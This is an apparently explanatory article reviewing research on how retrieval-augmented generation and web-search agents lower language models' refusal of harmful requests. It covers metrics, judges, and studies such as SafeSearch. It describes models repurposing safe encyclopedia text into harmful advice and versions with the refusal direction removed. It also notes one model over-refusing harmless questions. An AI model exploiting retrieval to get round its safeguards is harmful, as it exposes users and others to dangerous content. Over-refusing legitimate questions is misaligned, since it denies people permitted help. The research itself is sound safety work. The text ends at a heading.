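# How often language models refuse harmful requests with and without web search

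## What is compared when a model answers with and without search?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, using patterns it learned from a large body of writing. Companies that offer LLMs as chat assistants train them to decline some requests, such as those for help with weapons, fraud or self-harm. Many of these companies also connect their models to outside text, such as a firm's internal documents, an encyclopedia or the open web. This tends to make answers more accurate and current, but it also changes the conditions under which the model receives a harmful request. Between 2024 and 2026, several research groups gave the same models the same harmful requests with and without retrieved text, and often found more unsafe answers with it. How strong this evidence is depends on exactly what the researchers varied and what they counted.

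### How developers train refusal

After training a model on general text, developers teach it to refuse through further training called fine-tuning. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) describe the resulting models as obeying benign requests and refusing harmful ones.

In the simplest method, developers collect harmful requests, pair each with a suitable refusal, and train the model to reproduce the refusals. In a second method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people mark the better of two answers to the same request, a separate model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the LLM to produce answers that the separate model scores highly. Lambert notes in a lecture course on RLHF that a landmark 2022 paper used this method for both helpfulness and harmlessness. In December 2022, Constitutional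 AI replaced part of the human labour with AI feedback. The model criticises and revises its own answers against a written list of principles, and also produces the comparisons for later training.

All of these methods mainly correct the written answer. *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) points out that a model with tools first decides whether to use one, and that training on written answers does not directly supervise this decision.

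The training conversations also involved few tools. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) reports that when the company trained its Claude 4 family, nearly all of its harmlessness exercises were chats with a user and involved no tool calls. Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, *Teaching Claude why*, describes the basic exercise as a harmful request in the user's message, usually with no system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of a conversation). Anthropic trained the models this way because people mostly used them for chat, and chat data had been enough to make them behave well there.

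Anthropic has since added tool descriptions to some of these exercises, so the account fits models up to about 2025 better than later ones. It also comes from only one developer. For the industry as a whole, the evidence is mainly the judgement of outside researchers. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) describes current safety fine-tuning as "primarily designed for non-RAG settings", meaning settings without retrieved documents. One experiment is consistent with this judgement. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) tested four models that had already had safety training on 144 multi-step tasks with simulated tools. It reports that the models behaved unsafely and that further safety training made their behaviour much safer.

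### Three arrangements for the same question

In the **closed-book** arrangement the model answers from what it learned in training. It receives an instruction and a question, and nothing else. An and colleagues write this as

r = G(i′, q)

where G is the model, i′ the instruction, q the question and r the response.

**Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG)** adds a separate program, the retriever. The retriever takes the question, searches a collection and returns the documents that match best. A template then joins the instruction, the documents and the question into one prompt, and the model answers:

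r = G(i, D, q)

D stands for the retrieved documents. In An and colleagues' experiment, D was five paragraphs from English Wikipedia, which the retriever picked using a standard keyword-matching formula. The model cannot influence which documents it receives or decline to search, because the search happens before it reads the question.

A **search agent** can make that choice. Its prompt contains a tool schema, a structured description of the available tools and their inputs. The model either answers the question at once or writes a tool call, which is structured output that triggers a program to run a search or fetch a page. The program adds the result to the prompt, and the model then answers or searches again. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) divides the process into query formulation, document retrieval, context augmentation (placing the retrieved text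 in the prompt) and response generation.

An and colleagues' notation stops at RAG, but it extends easily. Let i″ be an instruction that includes the tool schema, and c the model's tool call. For a single search,

c = G(i″, q), and then r = G(i″, q, c, D(c))

where D(c) is whatever the call brings back. The documents now depend on the model's own output. Two agents with the same question may read different pages, and an agent that makes no call reads none. *Before Retrieval Begins* uses the term tool admission for the decision to make the call, which the model takes before it sees anything the tool returns.

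This freedom makes agents hard to compare, so some experiments limit it. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal and colleagues put a web address in the request and stored the page in advance, so that every model that fetched it read the same text. This makes the test somewhat less realistic, since the model no longer writes a query or picks a source.

The symbols i, i′ and i″ stand for different instructions. An and colleagues told the closed-book model to use only its own knowledge and the RAG model to use only the documents. Going from closed-book to RAG therefore changes the instruction as well as adding documents, and either could cause a difference in the answers. The researchers kept the rest of the wording as similar as they could, and they also tried a RAG instruction that allowed both sources of knowledge. Unsafe answers were about as common under both RAG instructions, so the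 restriction to documents probably matters little. But both RAG instructions still direct the model to work from documents, and none of the three settings pairs the closed-book instruction with retrieved text.

The problem is larger with agents because ready-made agent software adds its own prompts. Nawal and colleagues built their own pipeline to avoid this. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) used two existing frameworks, which are closer to what developers deploy but leave more differences between the agent and the plain model. They suspect that some of the change they measured comes from instructions to retrieve and answer, which may outweigh safety instructions.

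### The requests

Four published request sets recur in these experiments.

- *HarmBench* (2024) is a general collection of harmful requests, and *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) lists cybercrime, misinformation, and chemical and biological harm among its subjects.
- *AgentHarm* (2024) contains harmful tasks for agents, each with the specific tools that an agent would need to carry it out.
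- XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts on subjects such as discrimination, violence and fraud, alongside safe prompts that test for needless refusal.
- *SafeArena* (2025) has 250 harmful tasks for agents that operate websites, in five categories that include harassment and misinformation.

### What the researchers count

The **refusal rate** is the share of requests that the model declines to fulfil. A crude way to measure it is to search each answer for stock apologies. Arditi and colleagues did this but added a separate safety score, because a phrase search cannot detect harmful content in the rest of the answer. Most later studies use a judge, which is a model or classifier that labels each answer.

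Refusal judges need a rule for replies that fail to answer a request for reasons other than its harmfulness. The judge in *AgentHarm* counts refusals on ethical, legal or moral grounds, but not those that cite technical trouble or incomplete information from a tool. The distinction matters more when a model is given documents, because it can then reply that they lack the answer, and a single count of refusals would count that reply as a safety refusal. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, labelled such replies separately from safety refusals and found that they generally became more common as the documents became less related to the request.

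The **unsafe-response rate** is the share of answers that a judge marks as harmful, and it depends a good deal on the judge. Indira Saravanan and Fraser ran three automated judges over the same answers, and the judges flagged 14%, 17% and 20% of them. Agreement between pairs of judges ranged from 0.47 to 0.66 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The trends across conditions were broadly similar under all three judges, so comparing conditions within one study that uses the same judge throughout is more reliable than comparing percentages from different studies. But the way unsafe responses are measured can also change within a study. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) used a judge for conversational answers but looked for particular tool calls in the conditions with tools.

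The **harmfulness score** rates one answer from 1 (safe refusal) to 5 (full harmful compliance). Nawal and colleagues prefer it in *Relevance as a Vulnerability* because models with retrieved text often comply in part, which a yes-or-no label hides. Average scores can be ambiguous, since a mean of 2 could describe a model that gives a slightly harmful answer every time or one that refuses three requests in four and complies fully with the fourth. *Before Retrieval Begins*, also by Nawal and colleagues, converts the score to a yes-or-no label, counting 3 or more as harmful. It also scores the answers an agent gives without calling its tool, since a model can still answer harmfully from memory. Yu and colleagues use a reversed five-point scale, with 5 as the safest answer.

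A model's refusal rate can change without a matching change in how safe its answers are. Suppose researchers give a model 200 harmful requests, first without search and then with it.

| Outcome | Closed-book | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 190 (95%) | 160 (80%) |
| Answer that the judge marks harmless | 8 (4%) | 34 (17%) |
| Answer that the judge marks harmful | 2 (1%) | 6 (3%) |

The refusal rate falls by 15 percentage points, while the unsafe-response rate rises by 2. Harmless answers, such as general information or advice on protecting oneself, replace a net 26 of the 30 lost refusals. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found many real answers of this kind, which the judges rated as neither refusals nor harmful.

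The change from 1% to 3% is a threefold rise, or a rise of two percentage points. Readers need the starting figure to interpret either description, because "threefold" alone sounds alarming and "two points" alone sounds trivial. Here the change is four answers, few enough that another sample of 200 requests might not show it. The direction of the change also depends on the denominator. Among the requests that the model did not refuse, the harmful share falls from 2 in 10 (20%) to 6 in 40 (15%), so counting only those answers would show an improvement.

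Yu and colleagues found a case where a model's refusal rate fell but its average safety score barely changed. On XSTest, a small Llama model refused 98% of the unsafe prompts closed-book and 86% as an agent with access to Wikipedia. Its safety score went from 4.96 to 4.81, with overlapping margins of error. The two measures can also fall together. On SafeArena's tasks, a small Qwen model's refusal rate fell from 90% to 62% with the same kind of agent, and its safety score fell from 4.82 to 3.78.

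### What could cause a difference

Comparing a closed-book model with an agent that searches freely measures the total change but does little to identify its cause, because the two differ in many ways at once. Besides the change of instruction, there are at least five possible causes.

Search could make a model's answers less safe in several ways. The retrieved page may contain the answer, and the model copies out what it would not have produced unaided. The page may instead only cover the same topic, which might lead the model to treat the request as an ordinary research task and fill the gaps from memory. Or the content may not matter, and the model may be less safe because the prompt is longer than the short ones used in much safety training. Indira Saravanan and Fraser designed their benchmark to distinguish these explanations. They wrote questions whose answers appear in known Wikipedia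 articles, then gave the model the article with the answer, related articles without it, random harmless articles, or nothing. If length alone were responsible, the random articles should increase unsafe answers as much as the related ones. The test is harder to interpret for refusal rates than for unsafe answers, because a model given irrelevant articles may also reply that the documents lack the answer.

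In the agent arrangement, having a tool available might also make the model refuse less often, even before it retrieves any page. Rodríguez and colleagues test this by changing the prompt in steps. They begin with plain conversation, add wording that casts the model as an agent, then make tools visible while still asking for a reply in ordinary text, and finally order the model to call a tool. None of these steps adds a retrieved document, so page content cannot explain a change in refusal between them.

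The last candidate explanation is that a model that has already fetched a page to meet a harmful request may be more inclined to complete the request. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal and colleagues compare three routes for the same page: pasted into the prompt, fetched in response to the harmful request, or fetched one turn earlier in response to a harmless instruction. Comparing pasting with fetching measures the overall effect of delivering the page through the tool. Comparing the two kinds of fetching tests more narrowly whether it matters that the model fetched the page for a harmful purpose, though imperfectly, because the version with the earlier fetch also splits one message into two.

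## Do retrieved documents in the prompt make unsafe answers more common?

In the main study of this question, most models gave unsafe answers more often when the prompt included retrieved documents. An and colleagues presented the study, which comes from the financial data company Bloomberg, in April 2025 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. The result went against a common assumption. As Indira Saravanan and Fraser explain, people expected documents from a trusted collection to make a model more reliable and therefore safer, and thought the main danger was someone planting malicious text in the collection. The study gives good evidence that unsafe answers became more common when the researchers added ordinary encyclopedia text, but its explanation for the increase is much less certain.

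### How the experiment worked

An and colleagues tested eleven models from 2023 and 2024 on 5,592 harmful questions across 16 risk categories. The models include Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, and two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Developers have since released much more capable models, so the figures below describe an earlier generation.

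The researchers split English Wikipedia into 20.5 million paragraphs, and the retriever picked five for each question. It scored paragraphs with BM25, a formula that matches keywords and ignores meaning. A paragraph scores higher the more of the question's words it contains. Rare words count for more than common ones, each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and the formula corrects for length so that long paragraphs don't score higher just because they contain more words. A question about a particular crime therefore tends to retrieve paragraphs that name the crime, whether they cover its history, the law against it or a film about it.

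Each model answered every question closed-book, meaning without retrieved paragraphs, and under both RAG instructions. One instruction limited the model to the paragraphs, and the other also allowed it to use its own knowledge. Meta's Llama Guard 2 then classified each answer as safe or unsafe, using the question and the answer but not the retrieved paragraphs.

Every model received the same questions in each condition, so harder questions in one condition cannot explain a difference between conditions.

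### How much the answers changed

Adding the paragraphs markedly changed the unsafe-response rate of eight of the eleven models, usually increasing it. The judge marked 0.3% of Llama-3-8B's answers as unsafe without the paragraphs (about 17 answers) and 9.2% with them (a little over 500). With this many questions, the sampling error on the higher figure is under one percentage point.

Sebastian Gehrmann, Bloomberg's head of responsible AI, presented the study at a finance conference five months later. Gehrmann (2025), in *Mitigating AI Content Risks in Finance*, describes the result as consistent across models, sizes and RAG set-ups. This slightly overstates the result, because the effect was common but three of the eleven models did not change much. The models that were safer without documents mostly remained the safer ones with them.

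Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers also fell into more risk categories with documents, all 16 compared with 7 closed-book. Part of this increase reflects the larger number of unsafe answers. If 17 answers were scattered at random over 16 equally large categories, about five categories would have none. Even so, a developer who tests a model closed-book and finds no unsafe answers in a category cannot assume that none will appear there once the model has documents.

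Unsafe answers were about equally common under both RAG instructions. This is a little surprising, because a model that kept strictly to five Wikipedia paragraphs should have had much less harmful material to draw on than one that could also use what it had learned in training. A likely reason is that models told to keep to the documents did not always do so.

An and colleagues also varied the number of paragraphs. A single paragraph was often enough to turn a safe answer into an unsafe one, and unsafe answers tended to become more common as they added more. They separately tested several existing methods of deliberately provoking harmful answers and found them less effective against models with documents than against models without them.

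### Unsafe answers that follow safe documents

The simplest explanation would be that BM25 sometimes finds a paragraph with dangerous content and the model repeats it. To test this, An and colleagues labelled the retrieved documents as safe or unsafe. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time after safe document sets, which made up 94.7% of the total, and 31.5% of the time after unsafe ones.

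The overall rate is the average of the two rates, weighted by how often each kind of document set occurred. With U for an unsafe answer, S for safe documents and H for harmful ones:

P(U) = P(S) × P(U given S) + P(H) × P(U given H)

= 0.947 × 0.079 + 0.053 × 0.315

= 0.0748 + 0.0167 = 0.0915

This matches the reported 9.2% apart from rounding. Of the unsafe answers, 81.8% (0.0748 / 0.0915) followed safe documents. The table gives the same calculation in approximate numbers of questions.

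| Label of the documents | Questions | Unsafe answers | Unsafe-response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5,296 | 418 | 7.9% |
| Unsafe | 296 | 93 | 31.5% |
| All | 5,592 | 511 | 9.1–9.2% |

Unsafe answers were about four times as common after unsafe documents as after safe ones, but unsafe documents were so rare that less than a fifth of all unsafe answers followed them. A filter that prevented every unsafe answer following a document set labeled unsafe would have lowered Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers only from 9.2% to about 7.5%.

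The fourfold gap does not isolate the effect of unsafe text, because BM25 retrieved documents based on each question. Questions that retrieved unsafe paragraphs may have differed from the rest, for instance by using more explicit terms, and a model might have answered them unsafely more often regardless of the documents.

The 7.9% is harder to explain this way. Closed-book, Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of all the questions, which is at most 20 answers after allowing for rounding. Even if all 20 were answers to the 5,296 questions with safe documents, its closed-book rate on those questions would be under 0.4%. The rate on the same questions rose to 7.9% when the model received documents that the researchers had labelled safe.

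An and colleagues saw two behaviours in such cases. Sometimes the model repurposed harmless text. For example, it could turn a paragraph on how investigators detect a type of fraud into advice on avoiding detection. At other times, the model added knowledge that appeared nowhere in the paragraphs, despite the instruction to use only what they contained. This would help to explain why permission to use its own knowledge changed so little.

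Neither observation explains why a model that refuses a question without documents answers it when given them, and An and colleagues only offer conjecture. They suggest that a harmless retrieved text can lead the model to recall harmful information from its training. According to Gehrmann's slides, the cause is that models are trained without documents but used with them, so they get little practice at finding answers in long texts, and the added text overwhelms their safeguards. VentureBeat's *Does RAG make LLMs less safe?*, which covered the study when it came out, noted that the Bloomberg researchers were not entirely certain of the cause.

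The test that varied the number of paragraphs cannot isolate the effect of prompt length, because each added paragraph also gives the model more text on the subject of the question and another chance of finding something useful. One paragraph was often enough, which fits poorly with an explanation based on length, since a question with a single Wikipedia paragraph is still a short prompt. In Indira Saravanan and Fraser's later experiment, unrelated articles produced the fewest unsafe answers of any condition, which is strong evidence that length alone is not responsible.

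The study shows that the risk was widespread among models that developers had trained mostly without documents. It cannot show that a model trained to refuse with documents in its prompt would behave the same way. Amanda Stent, Bloomberg's head of AI strategy and research, therefore overstated the findings when she told VentureBeat that the risk is inherent to RAG systems.

### Why Gemma-7B looked safe

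One of the eleven models, Google's Gemma-7B, seemed to stay safe when it received documents. But An and colleagues found that it was poor at reading documents and refused 22.2% of harmless questions.

Both weaknesses lower a model's unsafe-response rate without making it any better at recognising harm. A model that cannot extract information from a paragraph cannot repeat or repurpose harmful information either, and its confused or empty replies will count as safe. If it also refuses more than a fifth of harmless questions, many of its refusals of harmful ones may reflect a general reluctance to answer. A developer who chose Gemma-7B for its low unsafe-response rate would get a model that does badly at the task people use RAG for. A safety score with documents should therefore be reported alongside how well the model answers harmless questions from documents and how often it refuses them.

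Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested whether models are safe with documents only when they read them badly. They first confirmed that five newer models could read, using 1,000 harmless questions. The models answered between 4% and 10% correctly without documents, and between 82% and 92% correctly with a document that contained the answer. The researchers expected the best readers to be the most accurate on harmful questions too, but better readers tended to be less accurate on them (a correlation of −0.70). Five models are too few to establish a trend, but the result counts against the view that models that read better are less safe.

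The same experiment included a later model, Gemma-3-12B, which reads documents well. It answered 25.7% of the harmful questions accurately without a document and 74.9% when given one containing the answer. These rates measure accuracy, not judged harm, and Gemma-3-12B differs from Gemma-7B in many other ways. Still, they suggest that Gemma-7B's apparent safety was not a lasting feature of the Gemma family.

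### What the safety labels on documents can miss

The claim that safe documents lead to unsafe answers depends on the documents being labelled correctly. An and colleagues labelled a document unsafe only if two judges agreed, and then removed false positives by hand. Both steps make the unsafe label more reliable, but they can only add documents to the safe group, so the figure of 94.7% is more likely to be too high than too low.

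It is possible to work out how wrong the labels would have to be to explain the whole effect. Suppose that truly safe documents do nothing, so that 0.3% of the answers after them are unsafe, as in the closed-book condition. Suppose also that unsafe documents that the labelling missed are as harmful as those it caught, so that 31.5% of the answers after them are unsafe. If x is the share of mislabelled sets in the safe group, then

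0.315x + 0.003(1 − x) = 0.079

which gives x ≈ 0.24. About 1,290 of the 5,296 supposedly safe document sets would have to be unsafe, compared with the 296 that the researchers found. The labelling would have missed more than four in five. That is a very high rate of error for two judges and a manual check, so ordinary mistakes probably explain only part of the 7.9%.

A more serious problem is that "safe" may be the wrong property to measure. A neutral encyclopedia paragraph can contain the exact answer to a harmful question, and a judge may reasonably call the paragraph safe because it doesn't encourage harm. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found answers on Wikipedia to all 987 harmful questions in their benchmark. They also read accurate model answers that their safety judges had not flagged and found many that the judges probably should have, typically descriptions of historical events and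 nonviolent crimes. A judge that misses such a description in an answer may well miss it in a source document too.

An and colleagues' safe group therefore probably mixes documents that contain the answer in neutral language with documents that only share the question's subject. If a neutral document contains the answer, the model is passing on information it would otherwise have withheld, and a better document filter could help. If the document doesn't contain the answer, the change must lie in how the model treats the request. Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested the two cases separately and found that, for most of their models, documents without the answer left the unsafe-response rate near or below its closed-book level. But Nawal and colleagues found that even pages opposing the harmful act made some models less likely to refuse, which they attribute to the pages' topical relevance. A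 safety label doesn't show whether a document contains the answer or how closely it deals with the subject.

### The change of instruction

Some of the rise from 0.3% to 9.2% could also come from the instruction to work from documents. But An and colleagues made two comparisons that kept the type of instruction the same. The unsafe-response rate tended to rise as they added paragraphs under a RAG instruction, and it was higher after unsafe documents than after safe ones. The instruction cannot explain either difference, so the documents must have had some effect, unless the kind of question explains the second difference.

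These comparisons don't cover the step from no documents to one, where both the instruction and the text change. The missing control is a RAG instruction with no documents or irrelevant ones. Indira Saravanan and Fraser's condition with unrelated articles comes close, and its rate of unsafe answers was low, so a RAG prompt alone is unlikely to make them more common. But an instruction to use documents might still matter when combined with a relevant document, by encouraging the model to treat the request as a task of extracting an answer.

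### Relying on one judge

All of the unsafe-response rates come from Llama Guard 2. A copy of Meta's model card in Hugging Face's *Meta-Llama-Guard-2-8B-GGUF* gives Llama Guard 2's error rates on Meta's internal tests. It wrongly flagged 4.0% of safe text. The share of unsafe responses it missed ranged from 4.2% for violent crimes to 27.7% for self-harm, and was 26.3% for weapons of mass destruction. A model could therefore appear safer on self-harm than on violence partly because Llama Guard 2 misses more unsafe responses about self-harm. Comparing the same category with and without documents is more reliable than comparing different categories.

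The judge's categories do not match the study's one for one either. Meta trained Llama Guard 2 on 11 categories, according to its *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, and developers can supply their own in the prompt. An and colleagues used 16, so the judge's published error rates may not apply to all of the questions.

False alarms are the more obvious threat to the main result. At the 4.0% false-alarm rate from Meta's tests, the judge would have labeled 4.0% of Llama-3-8B's answers with documents unsafe even if all of them had been harmless. The researchers found 9.2%. The judge labeled only 0.3% of closed-book answers unsafe, so its false-alarm rate can be much lower than 4.0%, presumably because plain refusals are easy to classify. Answers based on documents contain more text about dangerous subjects and may cause more false alarms, so the true rise could be smaller than 8.9 points. False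 alarms would have to be more than twice as common as in Meta's tests to account for the whole rise.

An and colleagues found that Llama Guard 2 and the HarmBench judge agreed 85% of the time. The 15% disagreement is larger than the rise in Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers, so the exact figure of 9.2% deserves little weight. The disagreement does not overturn the direction of the change, because errors equally common in both conditions cannot produce a rise from almost nothing, although errors that depend on the style of the answer could. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) reports that language models used as safety evaluators agreed with human raters only 62% to 71% of the time, and that superficial features such as wordiness can sway them. These agreement rates are lower than earlier studies found for scoring the safety of single answers, so they may overstate the problem for a plain choice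 between safe and unsafe. Having people label a sample of answers without knowing which ones were written with documents would settle the matter better than using another automated judge.

An and colleagues avoided one known problem by hiding the retrieved paragraphs from the judge. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) used the same set-up with BM25 and Wikipedia, but studied the judges. They collected 54,179 answers from eight models and had five judges, including Llama Guard 2, assess each answer twice, once with only the question and once with the retrieved documents as well. Adding the documents changed the verdict in 8.4% of cases on average, and in 5% to 15% depending on the judge. Of 150 changed verdicts checked by hand, 64% had gone from right to wrong. If An and colleagues had shown Llama Guard 2 the documents, changes in the judge's behaviour could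 have been nearly as large as the change they were trying to measure in the models.

### Unsafe answers are not the same as lost refusals

An and colleagues' main figures measure how often the models gave unsafe answers, not how often they refused. With an unsafe-response rate of 9.2%, Llama-3-8B could have refused nearly all of the other questions or only half of them.

The rise in unsafe answers implies that the model produced more harmful content, which is the outcome that matters most to a developer. But that rise is not a reliable measure of how far the refusal rate fell. Yu and colleagues counted refusals directly, though for agents that run their own searches.

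## Do models that can search for themselves refuse less, and when do they choose to search?

Small models refuse harmful requests less often when they can run their own searches. Yu and colleagues tested five models with and without search tools, and the refusal rate was lower with search in every comparison. On their two sets of harmful requests, the rate fell by 7 to 41 percentage points. This result is harder to interpret than that of An and colleagues' RAG study, because a search agent can refuse or answer with or without searching first. The agent's safety therefore depends partly on when it chooses to search.

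### How far refusal rates fall

Yu and colleagues tested four open-weight models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and one commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Each model received the same requests without access to outside sources and as three different search agents. One agent searched Wikipedia and ran on the Agno software framework. The other two searched the open web through DuckDuckGo, one running on Agno and the other on AutoGen.

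The researchers also tested altered versions of the four open-weight models, without search. Other developers had published these versions after removing the refusal direction, a direction in a model's internal activations associated with refusing. The table shows refusal rates as percentages.

| Requests | Model | Closed-book | Wikipedia agent | Web agent (Agno) | Web agent (AutoGen) | Refusal direction removed |
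|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | Qwen2.5-3B | 96 | 68 | 55 | 82 | 6 |
| XSTest | Llama-3.2-3B | 98 | 86 | 88 | 88 | 79 |
| XSTest | Gemma-3-4B | 98 | 79 | 78 | 83 | 75 |
| XSTest | Mistral-7B | 95 | 81 | 79 | 78 | 47 |
| XSTest | GPT-4o-mini | 96 | 85 | 89 | 85 | – |
| SafeArena | Qwen2.5-3B | 90 | 62 | 67 | 72 | 10 |
| SafeArena | Llama-3.2-3B | 82 | 65 | 62 | 61 | 58 |
| SafeArena | Gemma-3-4B | 88 | 63 | 61 | 57 | 24 |
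| SafeArena | Mistral-7B | 86 | 57 | 57 | 47 | 46 |
| SafeArena | GPT-4o-mini | 75 | 68 | 57 | 63 | – |

Averaged across models and agents, the refusal rate was 16 percentage points lower with search on XSTest and 23 points lower on SafeArena. Individual results are imprecise, with margins of error of up to 12 points. But all 30 agent results are below the same model's closed-book rate, as are another 30 on two sets of questions about social groups. This pattern is very unlikely to be due to chance, even though the comparisons share closed-book baselines.

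Refusal rates fell less in larger models. Yu and colleagues tested the Wikipedia agent with four sizes of Gemma 3. On SafeArena, the refusal rate fell from 82% to 24% with the 1-billion-parameter model and from 91% to 70% with the 27-billion-parameter model. The gap between refusal rates with and without the agent never closed, as the researchers stress, but on XSTest it shrank from 31 points with the smaller of these models to 6 with the larger.

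Operator, a commercial OpenAI agent with many tools, refused 79% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, compared with 97% for a model without tools. Operator differs from that model in many ways besides search, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of search.

### Does wider access lower refusal further?

The published abstract of *Information Retrieval Induced Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) describes a consistent decline in refusal as models' access broadens from no search to Wikipedia and then to the open web. Refusal does fall from no search to Wikipedia, but it mostly does not fall further from Wikipedia to the web.

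On the two harmful sets, a web agent refused less often than the Wikipedia agent using the same model in 11 of 20 comparisons, more often in 7 and equally often in 2. On the questions about social groups, it refused less often in 14 of 20 comparisons. Web access may therefore lower refusal slightly more than Wikipedia access does, but not reliably.

Refusal rates can depend more on the agent software than on the source it searches. On XSTest, Qwen refused 55% of the time with one web agent and 82% with the other, although both used DuckDuckGo. With the Wikipedia agent, it refused 68% of the time. The two web agents' frameworks have different built-in instructions and ways of reading pages, and either difference could produce a gap this large.

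### Do search agents behave like models with refusal removed?

According to the same abstract, agents built on safety-trained models "often behave more unsafely than uncensored models without retrieval", where "uncensored" means the versions with the refusal direction removed. The results on harmful requests do not support this claim. In all 24 agent results on XSTest and SafeArena, across the four open-weight models, the agent refused at least as often as the uncensored model. In five of them, the two refusal rates were within five points of each other.

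The safety ratings of the answers show nearly the same result. On Yu and colleagues' scale, where 5 is safest, an agent scored below the altered model in only two of the 24 cases. Both were Mistral web agents on SafeArena. They scored 3.25 and 3.32, compared with 3.34 for the altered model, and these differences are far smaller than the margins of error.

The claim fits the questions about social groups better, since agents refused less than the altered models in 14 of 24 cases. But the alteration often had little effect on those questions. On one of the two sets, the altered Mistral still refused 93% of the time, versus 95% for the original, so an agent can refuse less than the altered model and still refuse most of the questions. Qwen is the only model whose refusals nearly disappeared after the alteration on all four sets, and its agents' refusal rates were at least 49 percentage points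 higher than the altered version's on both harmful sets.

A separate test gives the claim some support. Yu and colleagues built a Llama-3.2-3B agent that retrieved Wikipedia text by similarity of meaning. It refused 68% of XSTest's unsafe prompts and 36% of SafeArena's tasks, while the altered Llama refused 78% and 54%. Even so, the agent's answers scored as slightly safer than the altered model's on XSTest (4.59 against 4.41) and about equally safe on SafeArena.

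### How much retrieved text it takes

Yu and colleagues also varied the amount and accuracy of retrieval, using Llama-3.2-3B and Wikipedia. Their simplest agent ran one search and read one document, while a more thorough agent ran four rounds of search and retrieved ten documents in each. Reading one document caused most of the drop in refusals and safety scores, and the extra searching lowered them only slightly further. This matches An and colleagues' result for single Wikipedia paragraphs.

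To test accuracy, the researchers used an optimisation program to improve the thorough agent's queries. This raised the share of relevant documents among the top five results from 16.8% to 49.7% on a set of fact-checking claims. The agent did not become less safe, and on several measures it became slightly safer. This is mildly reassuring for developers who want to improve their search tools, but the accuracy figures come from harmless claims, and the improvement may have been smaller for harmful requests.

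Yu and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of retrieved text changes how the model behaves. Their experiment cannot establish this, because even the simplest agent also had a tool and its own instructions. An agent whose searches returned nothing would have been a useful control.

### Harmful answers from search agents

*SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2026) measured the unsafe-response rate instead of the refusal rate. It compared closed-book models, RAG and search agents on the same requests. RAG and the agents both used BM25 to search the same copy of Wikipedia. The RAG system searched once with the user's own words, while the agent could write up to three queries or none.

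For two of the models, the researchers also trained the agent to be more useful, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to ordinary quiz questions instead of answers that people preferred. The training included no harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of responses that were unsafe on two published sets, the Redteaming Resistance Benchmark (919 requests) and StrongREJECT (313 requests).

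| Requests | Model | Closed-book | RAG | Search agent | Agent trained for usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redteaming Resistance | Qwen2.5-3B | 29.8 | 50.9 | 39.8 | 51.4 |
| Redteaming Resistance | Qwen2.5-7B | 16.2 | 44.3 | 29.1 | 32.4 |
| Redteaming Resistance | Qwen2.5-14B | 10.5 | 21.7 | 11.8 | – |
| Redteaming Resistance | Mistral-NeMo-8B | 5.9 | 9.9 | 12.7 | – |
| StrongREJECT | Qwen2.5-3B | 31.3 | 70.4 | 52.7 | 63.5 |
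| StrongREJECT | Qwen2.5-7B | 14.3 | 51.0 | 27.3 | 36.3 |
| StrongREJECT | Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8 | 17.3 | 7.9 | – |
| StrongREJECT | Mistral-NeMo-8B | 1.9 | 11.4 | 11.2 | – |

Zhan and colleagues summarise these results by saying that search agents produce up to twice as many harmful outputs as the base models, and up to three times as many after training for usefulness. The first figure fits Qwen2.5-7B, whose rate of harmful outputs on StrongREJECT rose from 14.3% to 27.3%. It understates the change in Mistral-NeMo, whose rate rose almost sixfold from a very low base. For Qwen2.5-14B, the agent was about as safe as the closed-book model. The largest increase after training in the table is from 14.3% to 36.3%, or about two and a half times. On a third set, of requests disguised to get past refusals, the rates were high even without search and changed little with it.

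RAG was usually less safe than the agent. Qwen2.5-14B's unsafe-response rate, for example, roughly doubled when the researchers always gave it documents, but hardly changed when it could decide whether to search. Zhan and colleagues attribute the difference to the agent's freedom not to search. The agent also wrote its own queries, so the pages it read may have been less harmful than those the RAG system found by searching for the harmful request itself.

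Zhan and colleagues had a judge classify every search query as safe or unsafe. On both sets in the table, harmful answers were least common when the agent didn't search and most common when it made at least one unsafe query. Across all the agents, the correlation was 0.75.

This correlation does not show that unsafe queries cause unsafe answers, because a model that fails to recognise a request as harmful, or is already inclined to help, will probably write both. Zhan and colleagues tested for causation more directly by blocking the trained Qwen2.5-7B agent's unsafe queries. Its unsafe-response rate fell only from 32.4% to 30.5% on one set and from 36.3% to 31.1% on the other. Unsafe queries therefore probably cause some of the unsafe responses, but the agent still gives many without them.

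The exact rates depend on the judge, as in other studies. The *SafeSearch* preprint (2025) reports that its main judge's safety labels matched human labels on 89.1% of 192 answers. According to that judge, training for usefulness raised the Qwen2.5-7B agent's unsafe-response rate on StrongREJECT from 27.3% to 36.3%, an increase of 9 percentage points. With Claude Sonnet 4, a more accurate judge, the rate rose from 35.4% to 40.6%, or about 5 points.

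### Does training a model to search remove its refusals?

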